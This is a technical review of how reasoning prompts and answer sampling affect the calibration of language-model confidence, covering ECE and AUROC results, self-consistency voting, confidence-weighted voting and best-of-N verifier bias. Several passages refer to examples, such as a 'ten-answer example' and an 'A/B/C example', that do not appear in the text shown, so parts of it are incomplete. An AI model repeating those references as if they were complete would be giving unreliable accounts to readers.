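Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident even when they answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration for such immediate answers in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each available in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects and four options per question, and tested the instruction-tuned versions with and without the *chat template*, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model.

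The researchers compared several kinds of confidence, including the probability of the answer letter and a percentage that the model stated. They also used *P(True)*, for which one shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of "true" as the confidence. These are averages over the six models:

| | Accuracy | ECE, answer probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
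|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 |
| Instruction-tuned, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 |
| Instruction-tuned, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 |

The last two columns are not comparable with the answer probability, because for those measures the researchers proposed all four options in turn, so three of every four proposed answers were wrong. Within each column, instruction tuning accounts for most of the rise and the template adds a little. The effect varied greatly between models. The ECE of the answer probability rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma 3.

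That Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would get by giving every answer a probability of 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, behave this way, putting nearly all the probability on one answer letter whatever the question. In such a model, ECE is close to the error rate, so it falls whenever accuracy rises, even if the probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This explains several of the apparent disagreements about chain-of-thought prompting.

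### Direct and step-by-step answers on MMLU

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of answering with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. It tested seven instruction-tuned models on all of MMLU, more than 15,000 questions. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked the model to think step by step, considering at least three steps, before giving the letter. Both prompts contained the same worked example, but only the step-by-step version included the reasoning. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

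Accuracy and the average probability of the chosen answer both rose with reasoning in all seven models. The probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since right answers already had higher probabilities and less room to rise. It may also reflect a change in which answers are wrong, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and leaves others.

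The table gives ECE for all questions and for the questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, step by step | Same answer, direct | Same answer, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
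| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning worsened ECE for five models and improved it for the two from OpenAI. On questions where a model gave the same answer under both prompts, reasoning worsened ECE for all seven. Accuracy on those questions is identical under the two prompts, so the difference in ECE can only come from changes in confidence.

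GPT-4o's overall improvement is compatible with this. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so a prompt that raises both can increase or decrease the difference. The following figures are invented, but they reproduce GPT-4o's four ECE values. Suppose the answer stays the same on 85% of questions and changes on 15%.

| | Confidence, direct | Accuracy, direct | Gap | Confidence, step by step | Accuracy, step by step | Gap |
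|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer (85%) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Changed answer (15%) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| All questions | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Reasoning raises confidence in both rows. On the changed answers, it corrects so many mistakes that accuracy rises more than confidence, and this outweighs the extra overconfidence on the other answers. A user who only wants the smallest average error may reasonably prefer GPT-4o's reasoned answers. But the gain comes from better answers, so a model that reasons without becoming more accurate only becomes more confident.

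The questions with unchanged answers are not a random sample and are probably easier than the rest, since every model had a lower ECE on them under both prompts. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. On questions with unchanged answers they rose for six models and stayed level for GPT-4o. On all questions they fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2-9B, whose ECE had risen slightly. (These scores go as high as 0.80, so they evidently add up the squared errors for all four options, on a scale that runs to 2.)

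Two of the traces that Fu, Conde and colleagues reproduce suggest that the probability still carries some information. In one, about the symptoms of anaphylaxis, the model's reasoning wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but the model then correctly chose it as the option that is not a symptom. Its confidence was still about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning. In the other, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly about a moral question and gave its wrong answer a probability of 94%, whereas answers reached through correct reasoning typically received more than 99%. A gap of five points at the top of the scale might help to rank answers, but neither number is a believable estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

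Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested on a larger scale how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. With a step-by-step prompt, Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate on three multiple-choice datasets, but the AUROC of its answer probability fell. It dropped from 0.860 to 0.774 on science questions, from 0.798 to 0.747 on common-sense questions and from 0.800 to 0.761 on MMLU. The accuracies they report for this model are oddly high (80.8% on MMLU without reasoning, against 69% in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues), so the change between prompts is more reliable than the absolute figures.

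Models used to judge text show the same narrowing. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that step-by-step reasoning often narrowed the distribution over possible scores, and that leaving the reasoning out often improved the judgments.

The improvement in that 2025 paper was greater when the verdict was the mean of the distribution than when it was the most likely score. The likely reason is implicit answer conditioning, an effect that *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also reports in judge models.

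### Two earlier studies

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested GPT-3 on 329 questions, some needing a chain of inferences ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?") and others only a fact. When the prompt asked for reasoning, ECE averaged over two confidence signals fell from 30.3% to 29.6%, but a different measure, MacroCE, rose from 54.6% to 62.3%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such prompts help calibration overall but harm it for individual answers.

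MacroCE combines the average shortfall from full confidence on right answers with the average confidence on wrong ones. By definition it is the mean of the two, but some of the reported values exceed 100%, which is possible only for their sum:

MacroCE = (1 − mean confidence when right) + mean confidence when wrong

MacroCE equals 1 minus the difference between the mean confidence on right answers and the mean confidence on wrong answers, so it measures how far apart the two are. A perfectly calibrated model can do badly on it. In the earlier ten-answer example, the constant score of 0.6 has a MacroCE of 100%.

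The results for each signal are more informative than the averages. Here the token probability is an average over the tokens of the answer.

| | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| ECE, token probability | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| ECE, P(True) | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| MacroCE, token probability | 67.8% | 82.6% |
| MacroCE, P(True) | 41.5% | 42.0% |

ECE changed by less than one point for each signal, which means little with 329 questions. Accuracy rose by about seven points, so if GPT-3 was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have risen by nearly as much. The increase in MacroCE came almost entirely from the token probability. The gap between its mean for right and wrong answers shrank from 32 points to 17, while the gap for P(True) stayed at about 58. These results fit the later ones, in that reasoning made the token probability worse at separating right answers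 from wrong ones, while the gain in accuracy kept ECE steady.

The content of the reasoning also affects calibration. Zhao and colleagues designed a prompt that asks for relevant facts, then their sources, then reflection on them, and finally an answer. It reduced the ECE of the token probability to 13.9%, with an accuracy of 64.0%. With this prompt, GPT-3 added a reservation to 8.8% of its answers, such as a remark that the evidence was insufficient, compared with 3.9% after ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Confidence was lower on the answers with reservations. The prompt also lowered ECE in three open models with 13 billion parameters, so reasoning that states doubts explicitly can partly offset the usual inflation of confidence.

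*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) measured confidence by whether a model keeps its answer when asked to think again. On 250 questions about logical fallacies, GPT-4o changed 18% of its answers and GPT-4-turbo changed 88%, though both had stated a confidence of 100 for every answer. Mistral Large 2 changed 98%. Accuracy fell from 66% to 45% for GPT-4-turbo and from 68% to 33% for Mistral, but rose from 62% to 66% for GPT-4o.

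A more elaborate prompt that made the models plan their reasoning before solving the problem left GPT-4-turbo and Mistral much less likely to change their answers. That resembles the rise in answer probability, but keeping an answer isn't the same as assigning it a high probability, and how often the models kept their answers depends heavily on wording. On questions about causation, the models changed fewer answers when the request to think again presented double-checking as routine, and fewest when they had just stated their confidence.

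### Stated confidence and P(True) after reasoning

A model that states a confidence near 100% before reasoning has little room to become more confident. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four prompts, ranging from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches and check the work. Accuracy was 0.46 with the first prompt and 0.74 with the last, and the gap between mean stated confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.49 to 0.25. Mean confidence therefore rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98, so the gap narrowed because the answers improved, as with GPT-4o's answer probabilities.

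This is weak evidence, because only 42% of the responses in the experiment were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath also report ECE values that are all about 0.1 or less, which cannot be right because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

Müller and colleagues used a much larger sample of seven datasets, containing science and mathematics questions and long written answers. Instruction-tuned models gave only a few different confidence values, which were mostly high and unrelated to accuracy. P(True) was also poorly calibrated, and of the four methods tested, only agreement among repeated answers worked well. All the models in this part of the benchmark reasoned before answering, so the results do not show whether reasoning made calibration worse.

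In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, one model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. After a prompt to break the problem into steps, it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated confidence in the wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. It is less clear whether this is typical. They compared eight methods of detecting wrong answers across four models, four datasets, three reasoning prompts and two ways of marking answers, and AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations. They describe methods based on self-evaluation, including stated confidence, as the worst affected, but the declines they list for the other seven methods add up to 398. That leaves 42 for stated confidence, fewer than half of its 96 combinations.

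P(True) requires the model to assess an answer, and a persuasive trace can influence that assessment. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested this with answers from another model, DeepSeek-v3.1. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning as well as the answer, its acceptance rate rose from 63.8% to 93.6%, and the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B already accepted 90.2% of the answers without the reasoning, so it changed little.

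A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Confidence was higher in the model's own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 for a stated percentage. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The request for a percentage also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference in stated percentages. Moving a finished answer into the user's turn is still an easy way to reduce overconfidence. They did not test this with a reasoning trace attached, and the trace's persuasive effect might remain.

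### Differences between tasks and between measures

Reasoning is most likely to harm calibration where it adds little accuracy. In tests by Fu, Conde and colleagues, confidence rose in nearly every subject. It rose most in the sciences, where accuracy also tended to rise. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, accuracy barely changed or even fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

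Results on factual questions are less uniform. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.046 to 0.087. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it lowered ECE from 0.386 to 0.346 but also lowered AUROC from 0.794 to 0.569. ECE alone would not show that the confidence scores had become much worse at identifying mistakes on TruthfulQA.

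How researchers mark answers can matter as much as the task. Among other methods, Cheng and colleagues tested perplexity, which reflects the average probability of the tokens in a response. Reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity in 41 of 48 combinations when they marked answers by matching the text, but in only 23 of 48, about what chance would produce, when they marked answers by meaning. A step-by-step prompt also changes how a model phrases its answer, and exact matching can count a rephrased correct answer as wrong. The evidence from multiple-choice questions avoids this problem.

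Sorting the findings by signal separates the real disagreements from the apparent ones.

| Signal | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Wider when the answer is unchanged; may narrow overall if accuracy rises enough | Usually worse on multiple-choice questions |
| P(True) | Almost unchanged in GPT-3; poor after long answers in newer models | Almost unchanged in GPT-3; a visible trace can mislead a judge |
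| Stated confidence | Large before and after; narrows mainly when accuracy rises | Mixed |

Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered GPT-3's ECE but raised that of most later models. These results mostly don't conflict, because ECE mixes changes in confidence with changes in accuracy. The models do still differ, since on questions where the answer stayed the same, reasoning added 0.15 to the ECE of both Llama models but only 0.02 to GPT-4o's. Nobody has established whether this is due to size, training or a lack of room for confidence to rise further.

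The best confidence signal before reasoning also differs between models. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used confidence in a direct answer to decide whether a model should reason. Token probabilities worked best for GPT-OSS-20B and P(True) for Qwen3-32B, while no signal consistently beat random choice for Qwen3-8B. With the right signal, the two larger models reasoned on 30–40% fewer questions and were as accurate as when they reasoned on every question.

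The effect of reasoning itself on stated confidence and P(True) remains uncertain, and results for reasoning-trained models do not settle it. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning worsened calibration on climate and health questions, but GPT-5's ECE on *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was about the same at low, standard and high effort (0.078, 0.067 and 0.076). Comparing unchanged answers would separate confidence from accuracy for these signals too, but Fu, Conde and colleagues did this only for the answer-token probability.

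## Estimating the answer's probability by sampling many reasoning traces

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced, estimates the marginal answer probability in four steps:

1. Sample n responses to the question independently, each with its own trace.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing.
4. Count the responses that end on each answer and divide by n.

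In symbols, the vote share of answer a is

p̂(a|x) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where a_i is the answer of the i-th response and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used the counts mainly to choose an answer. With 40 responses per question, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single response in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. The team expected this gain because different correct arguments should reach the same answer, while mistakes should lead to different ones. Phan and colleagues later used the latent-variable model to describe self-consistency as a Monte Carlo algorithm (one that works by random sampling) for finding the most likely answer under the marginal distribution. The counts also provide a confidence score without further sampling. Wang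 and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the vote correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied a similar average in a setting where the true probabilities are known. They trained small language models on examples from artificial networks of 100 linked variables, each showing only part of a network. They then asked the models for the probability of one variable given another that had never appeared alongside it. When the training examples showed neighbouring variables, the models came closer to the true probability by generating intermediate variables first and averaging the resulting probability over ten such chains. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so the remaining error comes mainly from what the model has learned.

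### Sampling error

Take an answer whose marginal probability is p. Each response contributes 1 to its count with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has mean p and variance p − p² = p(1 − p). The responses are independent, so the variance of their average is

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) / n

For p = 0.6, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.155 with 10 responses, 0.077 with 40 and 0.039 with 160, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

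These errors are large for a single question. With ten responses, an answer the model reaches 60% of the time gets four votes or fewer about one time in six. An answer with a marginal probability of 0.1 gets no votes in 35% of batches of ten, so a vote share of zero doesn't mean the model never gives that answer.

An evaluator estimating an average over many questions can gain more from adding questions than from sampling more responses to each. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) considers a fixed number of calls to a model that gives yes-or-no answers. Its analysis favours making the number of questions roughly equal to the number of calls per question, such as 100 questions with 100 calls each for a budget of 10,000.

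### Estimation error and model error

More sampling brings the vote share closer to the model's marginal probability, which may itself be far from the truth. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two problems. Let c be 1 if answer a is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared error of the vote share is then

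E[(p̂ − c)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

They call the first term *estimation error* and the second *model error*. The cross term vanishes because the vote share of any answer chosen before sampling is an unbiased estimate of its probability. For p = 0.6, the estimation error is 0.024 with ten responses and 0.006 with 40. The model error is 0.16 if the answer is correct and 0.36 if it is wrong, no matter how many responses are sampled.

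Model error doesn't imply miscalibration. If answers with p = 0.6 are correct on exactly 60% of questions, the marginal probability is perfectly calibrated, but the average model error is still 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. When the marginals are calibrated, the average model error equals p(1 − p), and the total expected squared error with n responses is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n). Ten responses therefore give an expected squared error only 10% above what unlimited sampling would achieve. The increase is small despite the standard deviation of 0.155 because the outcome is so uncertain that a moderate error in the forecast adds little.

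If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make the majority vote more likely to return it. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of MATH-500 problems, a model produced the correct answer at least once but a more frequent wrong answer outvoted it. Sampling therefore doesn't ensure that marginal probabilities match accuracy. That match depends on the model and its training.

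### Why the winner's share is too high

The vote share is an unbiased estimate of an answer's probability if the answer is chosen before sampling. But a system normally reports the share of whichever answer won, and that share is too high on average. With only one sample, for example, it is always 1.

Suppose that a model gives two answers with equal probability. Three responses all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise they split two to one. The expected share of the winner is

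¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75

although each answer has a marginal probability of 0.5. The excess shrinks slowly, at about 0.4/√n for odd n.

| Responses | Expected share of the winner | Excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 51 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

This bias again comes from Jensen's inequality. It is small when one answer is far more likely than the others, because that answer is then the most common in nearly every set of samples. It is largest when the leading answers are close in probability, which is where a low confidence score would be most useful. Because of the bias, 80% agreement among five responses is weaker evidence than 80% among fifty.

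A simple remedy is to choose the answer using one batch of responses and measure its share in another. The share in the second batch is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's marginal probability, but each batch contains only part of the total samples.

In a small sample, the most common answer can also differ from the model's most probable answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model gives the correct one of two answers 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 responses to be right 90% of the time. With a split of 51% to 49%, the same reliability takes about 4,100 responses. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the required number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers.

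*CITE* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a given answer is the model's most frequent one. The test is "anytime-valid", so one can check the result after every response and stop early without weakening the guarantee. The experiments used budgets of 64 to 1,024 responses. A successful test shows which answer the model gives most often, but doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

Researchers who compare votes of different sizes usually store one pool of responses per question and draw random subsets from it, which adds noise. The method in *Which Answers Agree?* avoids this by computing the vote's average accuracy over every subset of a given size, using only the count of each answer. It does not remove the noise in the original pool.

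### Temperature

An answer's vote share estimates how often it appears under the sampling procedure used. This frequency equals the answer's marginal probability under the model only when sampling at temperature 1 with no other restriction. Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM-540B at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Settings like these favour tokens that were already likely and usually make the responses agree more.

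*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that sampling temperature can change agreement much more than accuracy. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement among a forecasting model's answers fell from 66% to 30%. The accuracy of single responses stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33% as the model began to produce malformed output. Agreement therefore greatly overestimated accuracy at a temperature of 0.2 and slightly underestimated it at 2.0. The model's stated confidence hardly changed across moderate temperatures.

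One can calibrate the score by adjusting the sampling temperature. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. The best temperature for calibration ranged from 1.0 for one model to 2.0 for another. When the temperature was chosen so that average agreement equalled average accuracy on just five labelled examples, ECE came close to the best value found in the search. But matching these averages does not ensure that agreement is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

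The best temperature for calibration need not be the best for accuracy. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that with many responses, voting was often most accurate near temperature 1.0, even though single responses became less accurate as the temperature rose. With few responses, lower temperatures worked better because they concentrate the votes on fewer answers, which makes the most common answer easier to identify.

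### Matching and counting answers

Merging equivalent answers can change which answer wins, as well as its share. Suppose 25% of responses give "1/2", 20% give "0.5" and 35% give "2", with the rest scattered. Counting exact strings makes "2" the winner, but merging "1/2" and "0.5" puts their shared value first with 45%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that merging can in this way turn a question where voting amplifies an error into one where voting helps.

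Programs need a different test of equivalence. Zhou and colleagues had the model write 100 test cases for each programming problem, ran every sampled program on them, and treated two programs as the same answer if their results matched. This method wrongly counts programs as agreeing when they differ only on untested inputs.

Some responses contain no readable answer, often because they reach the length limit. Suppose that three of eight responses fail and four of the other five agree. The leading answer's share is 0.8 of the readable responses but 0.5 of all eight. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) therefore reports its voting baseline both ways. Excluding failures loses information if long, unfinished traces are a sign of difficulty, while including them counts each one as a vote against the leading answer.

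### Averaging answer-token probabilities

A vote records only which answer each response reached. If the token probabilities are available, one can instead average the probability of answer a after each trace:

p̂(a|x) = (1/n) Σ_i p(a|x, r_i)

This is the form of average that Prystawski and colleagues used. It is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the vote, because it removes the randomness of sampling the answer after the trace. The law of total variance gives the size of the saving:

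p(1 − p) = Var[p(a|x,r)] + E[p(a|x,r) · (1 − p(a|x,r))]

The vote's variance per response is the left side. Averaging probabilities leaves only the first term on the right.

In the A/B/C example, the left side for answer A is 0.595 × 0.405 = 0.241. The first term on the right is 0.6 × 0.98² + 0.3 × 0.015² + 0.1 × 0.025² − 0.595² = 0.222. The variance falls by only about 8%, so 100 traces give the same precision as about 108 votes. The reduction is small because implicit answer conditioning has already made one answer nearly certain after each trace. If every trace states its answer outright, the two estimates are identical.

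### Weighting by the probability of the whole trace

Sampling already gives more weight to likely traces, since a trace that is twice as probable is drawn twice as often. Multiplying each vote by the probability of its trace counts that probability a second time and favours answers that have a few very likely traces, which tend to be short.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the double counting by including each distinct response only once. Their method, *perplexity consistency*, adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses that end on an answer. A response has to appear only once for its probability to enter the sum exactly. If k equally likely traces lead to an answer, each has probability p/k, and n samples miss any given one with probability (1 − p/k)^n. The expected estimate is therefore

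p · [1 − (1 − p/k)^n]

The shortfall shrinks exponentially with n, while the variance of a vote shrinks only as 1/n. Whether this is an advantage depends on k. The table shows how much of the probability the estimate still misses for an answer with p = 0.6.

| Traces that lead to the answer (k) | Missed after 10 samples | Missed after 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 92.6% |
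| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.992% |

If a million traces lead to an answer, it takes more than a million samples to find half of the answer's probability. Real models can produce far more traces than that. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, responses from Qwen3-14B averaged 5,284 tokens. If every token had probability 0.99, a response of that length would have a probability of about 10⁻²³, and thirty of them would add up to less than 10⁻²¹, which is useless as an estimate of a marginal probability of 0.6. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that convergence slows for answers with very low probability. But the rate depends on p/k, the answer's probability divided by the number of traces that lead to it, so convergence is also slow for a very likely answer that the model can reach in many ways.

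An early test suggests that the sums don't rank answers correctly either. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the whole response, which is the same as perplexity consistency when no response repeats. With these weights, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. Adjusting the probabilities for length raised accuracy to 74.1%, because the adjusted values were so similar that the weights had little effect.

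Zhou and colleagues report better results for InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, but these give little support to the exponential rate. On MATH, perplexity consistency matched plain voting's best result with 32 responses instead of 64. It did not reduce the number of responses needed on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. They also report halving the number on AIME, but the accuracy there was 9.0%, below the 9.4% it was supposed to match.

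These experiments may also have used length-adjusted probabilities. A baseline that uses only trace probability had an ECE of 67.7% and an accuracy of 27.4% on MathOdyssey. This combination requires high confidence on most questions, but the product of hundreds of token probabilities would usually be close to zero. If the weighted vote used the same values, it was close to an ordinary vote and did not test the theorem.

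The full method, RPC, first discards improbable responses. For each question, it fits two overlapping distributions to the response probabilities, one for a high group and one for a low group, and removes responses that probably belong to the low group unless their probability is above the mean. RPC matched the best plain vote with 50% to 71% fewer responses on the four benchmarks. With equal numbers of responses, it raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 26.1% and lowered average ECE from 13.4% to 12.4%. Discarding responses changes the distribution that the vote measures, so these gains can come from lower model error as well as faster estimation.

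Zhou and colleagues also tested a reasoning-trained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. With 16 responses, RPC reached 76.5% on AIME, compared with 70.4% for voting. But they computed this model's probabilities only from the text after the thinking segment, so the result does not show that the probability of a long trace is informative.

### Weighting by the model's own confidence

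Taubenfeld and colleagues ask the model to assess each response and use the assessment as its weight. Their method, *confidence-informed self-consistency* (CISC), has three steps after sampling:

1. Obtain a confidence c_i for each response, for example with P(True).
2. Convert the confidences into weights, w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ_j exp(c_j/T).
3. Add up the weights for each answer and return the answer with the largest total.

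T is separate from the sampling temperature. A very high T makes the weights equal, which results in a plain vote, and a very low T gives all the weight to the most confident response. Taubenfeld and colleagues used labelled questions to choose T for each model and confidence method.

They tested nine instruction-tuned models on four reasoning benchmarks. With P(True), ten responses matched the accuracy of a plain vote over an average of 18.6 responses. The assessment took little computation, since the model only had to read about 20 extra tokens and generate one. With the same number of responses, the relative gain in accuracy was only 1.1%. Voting accuracy rises slowly once there are several responses, so a small gain can replace many samples. The small size of the gain may partly explain why Althoubi found no significant improvement in any of 280 tests of weighted voting.

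The four confidence methods performed as follows. *Within-question discrimination* is the fraction of pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question in which the right one had higher confidence.

| Confidence method | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Plain votes matched by 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated yes-or-no verdict | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated score from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
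| Response probability, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated method helped least, because a weighted vote depends on differences among responses to the same question, which calibration does not measure. Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by how much they helped, although even P(True) is far from reliable on this measure.

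A CISC total is not an estimate of the marginal answer probability. Suppose three responses end on B with confidence 0.70 and two end on A with confidence 0.95. A's share is 40% in a plain vote, but under CISC it is 46% with T = 1 and 89% with T = 0.1. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T to make the vote accurate, so anyone using the total as a confidence score has to calibrate it separately.

### Marginal sharpening

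Counting votes works poorly when each response is a different program or proof. Arzhantsev and colleagues aim for the effect of a vote without comparing finished answers. Their method, *marginal sharpening*, tries to sample an answer from the distribution

p_K(a|x) = p(a|x)^K / Σ_b p(b|x)^K

At K = 1, this is the ordinary marginal distribution. As K grows, the probability concentrates on the most likely answer, which is the one a vote over unlimited responses would choose. In the A/B/C example, A's probability rises from 0.595 at K = 1 to 0.78 at K = 2 and 0.94 at K = 4.

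If K is a whole number, the numerator has a useful form:

p(a|x)^K = E[p(a|x,r₁) · p(a|x,r₂) · … · p(a|x,r_K)]

where r₁ to r_K are independent traces. This follows from writing the marginal as an average over traces and multiplying K copies of it. An answer scores well if it is probable after all K traces together.

The algorithm samples S groups of K traces and then writes a single answer, one token at a time. For each possible next token, it multiplies the token's probabilities after each of the K traces in a group, then averages these products over the groups, giving more weight to groups whose traces fit the answer so far. The method is approximate because it ignores how each token choice affects the probability of everything that could follow.

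The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the vote and with marginal sharpening (K = 32, S = 1), both using 32 traces per problem. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are programming benchmarks.

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

Voting remained slightly better in mathematics, where software can recognize equivalent answers, while marginal sharpening did better on code. An earlier method, power sampling, raises the probability of the entire response to a power, so one argument can gain probability at the expense of others that reach the same answer. On HumanEval+ with Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, power sampling took 115 minutes per problem and marginal sharpening took about 3.

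Marginal sharpening produces an answer but no estimate of p(a|x). The sharpened probability would be a poor substitute, because if the original marginals are calibrated, sharpening makes the leading answer's probability too high.

### Overconfidence from choosing the best candidate

Many systems sample several responses, score each with a separate model called a verifier, and return the one with the highest score. This *best-of-N* selection can make a score miscalibrated even if it was calibrated for individual responses. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) observed this with a 9-billion-parameter verifier. Individual responses that it scored between 80% and 90% were right 92% of the time, but responses in that range that were selected as the best of 32 were right only 78% of the time.

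Part of the reason is that the highest score is often too high, an effect that decision theorists call the *optimizer's curse*. The other part is question difficulty. In an invented example, half of the questions are easy, with 95% of responses correct, and the other half are hard, with 5% correct. The verifier gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.

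| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that score 0.9 | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| Accuracy of those responses | 99.4% | 32.1% | 90% |
| Questions where at least one of 32 scores 0.9 | almost 100% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when the system returns one of them | 99.4% | 32.1% | 66% |

For individual responses, a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated because most responses with that score come from easy questions. After selection, nearly every question has one response with a score of 0.9, so half of these responses come from hard questions. Their accuracy falls to 66%, even though the verifier and the responses themselves are unchanged.

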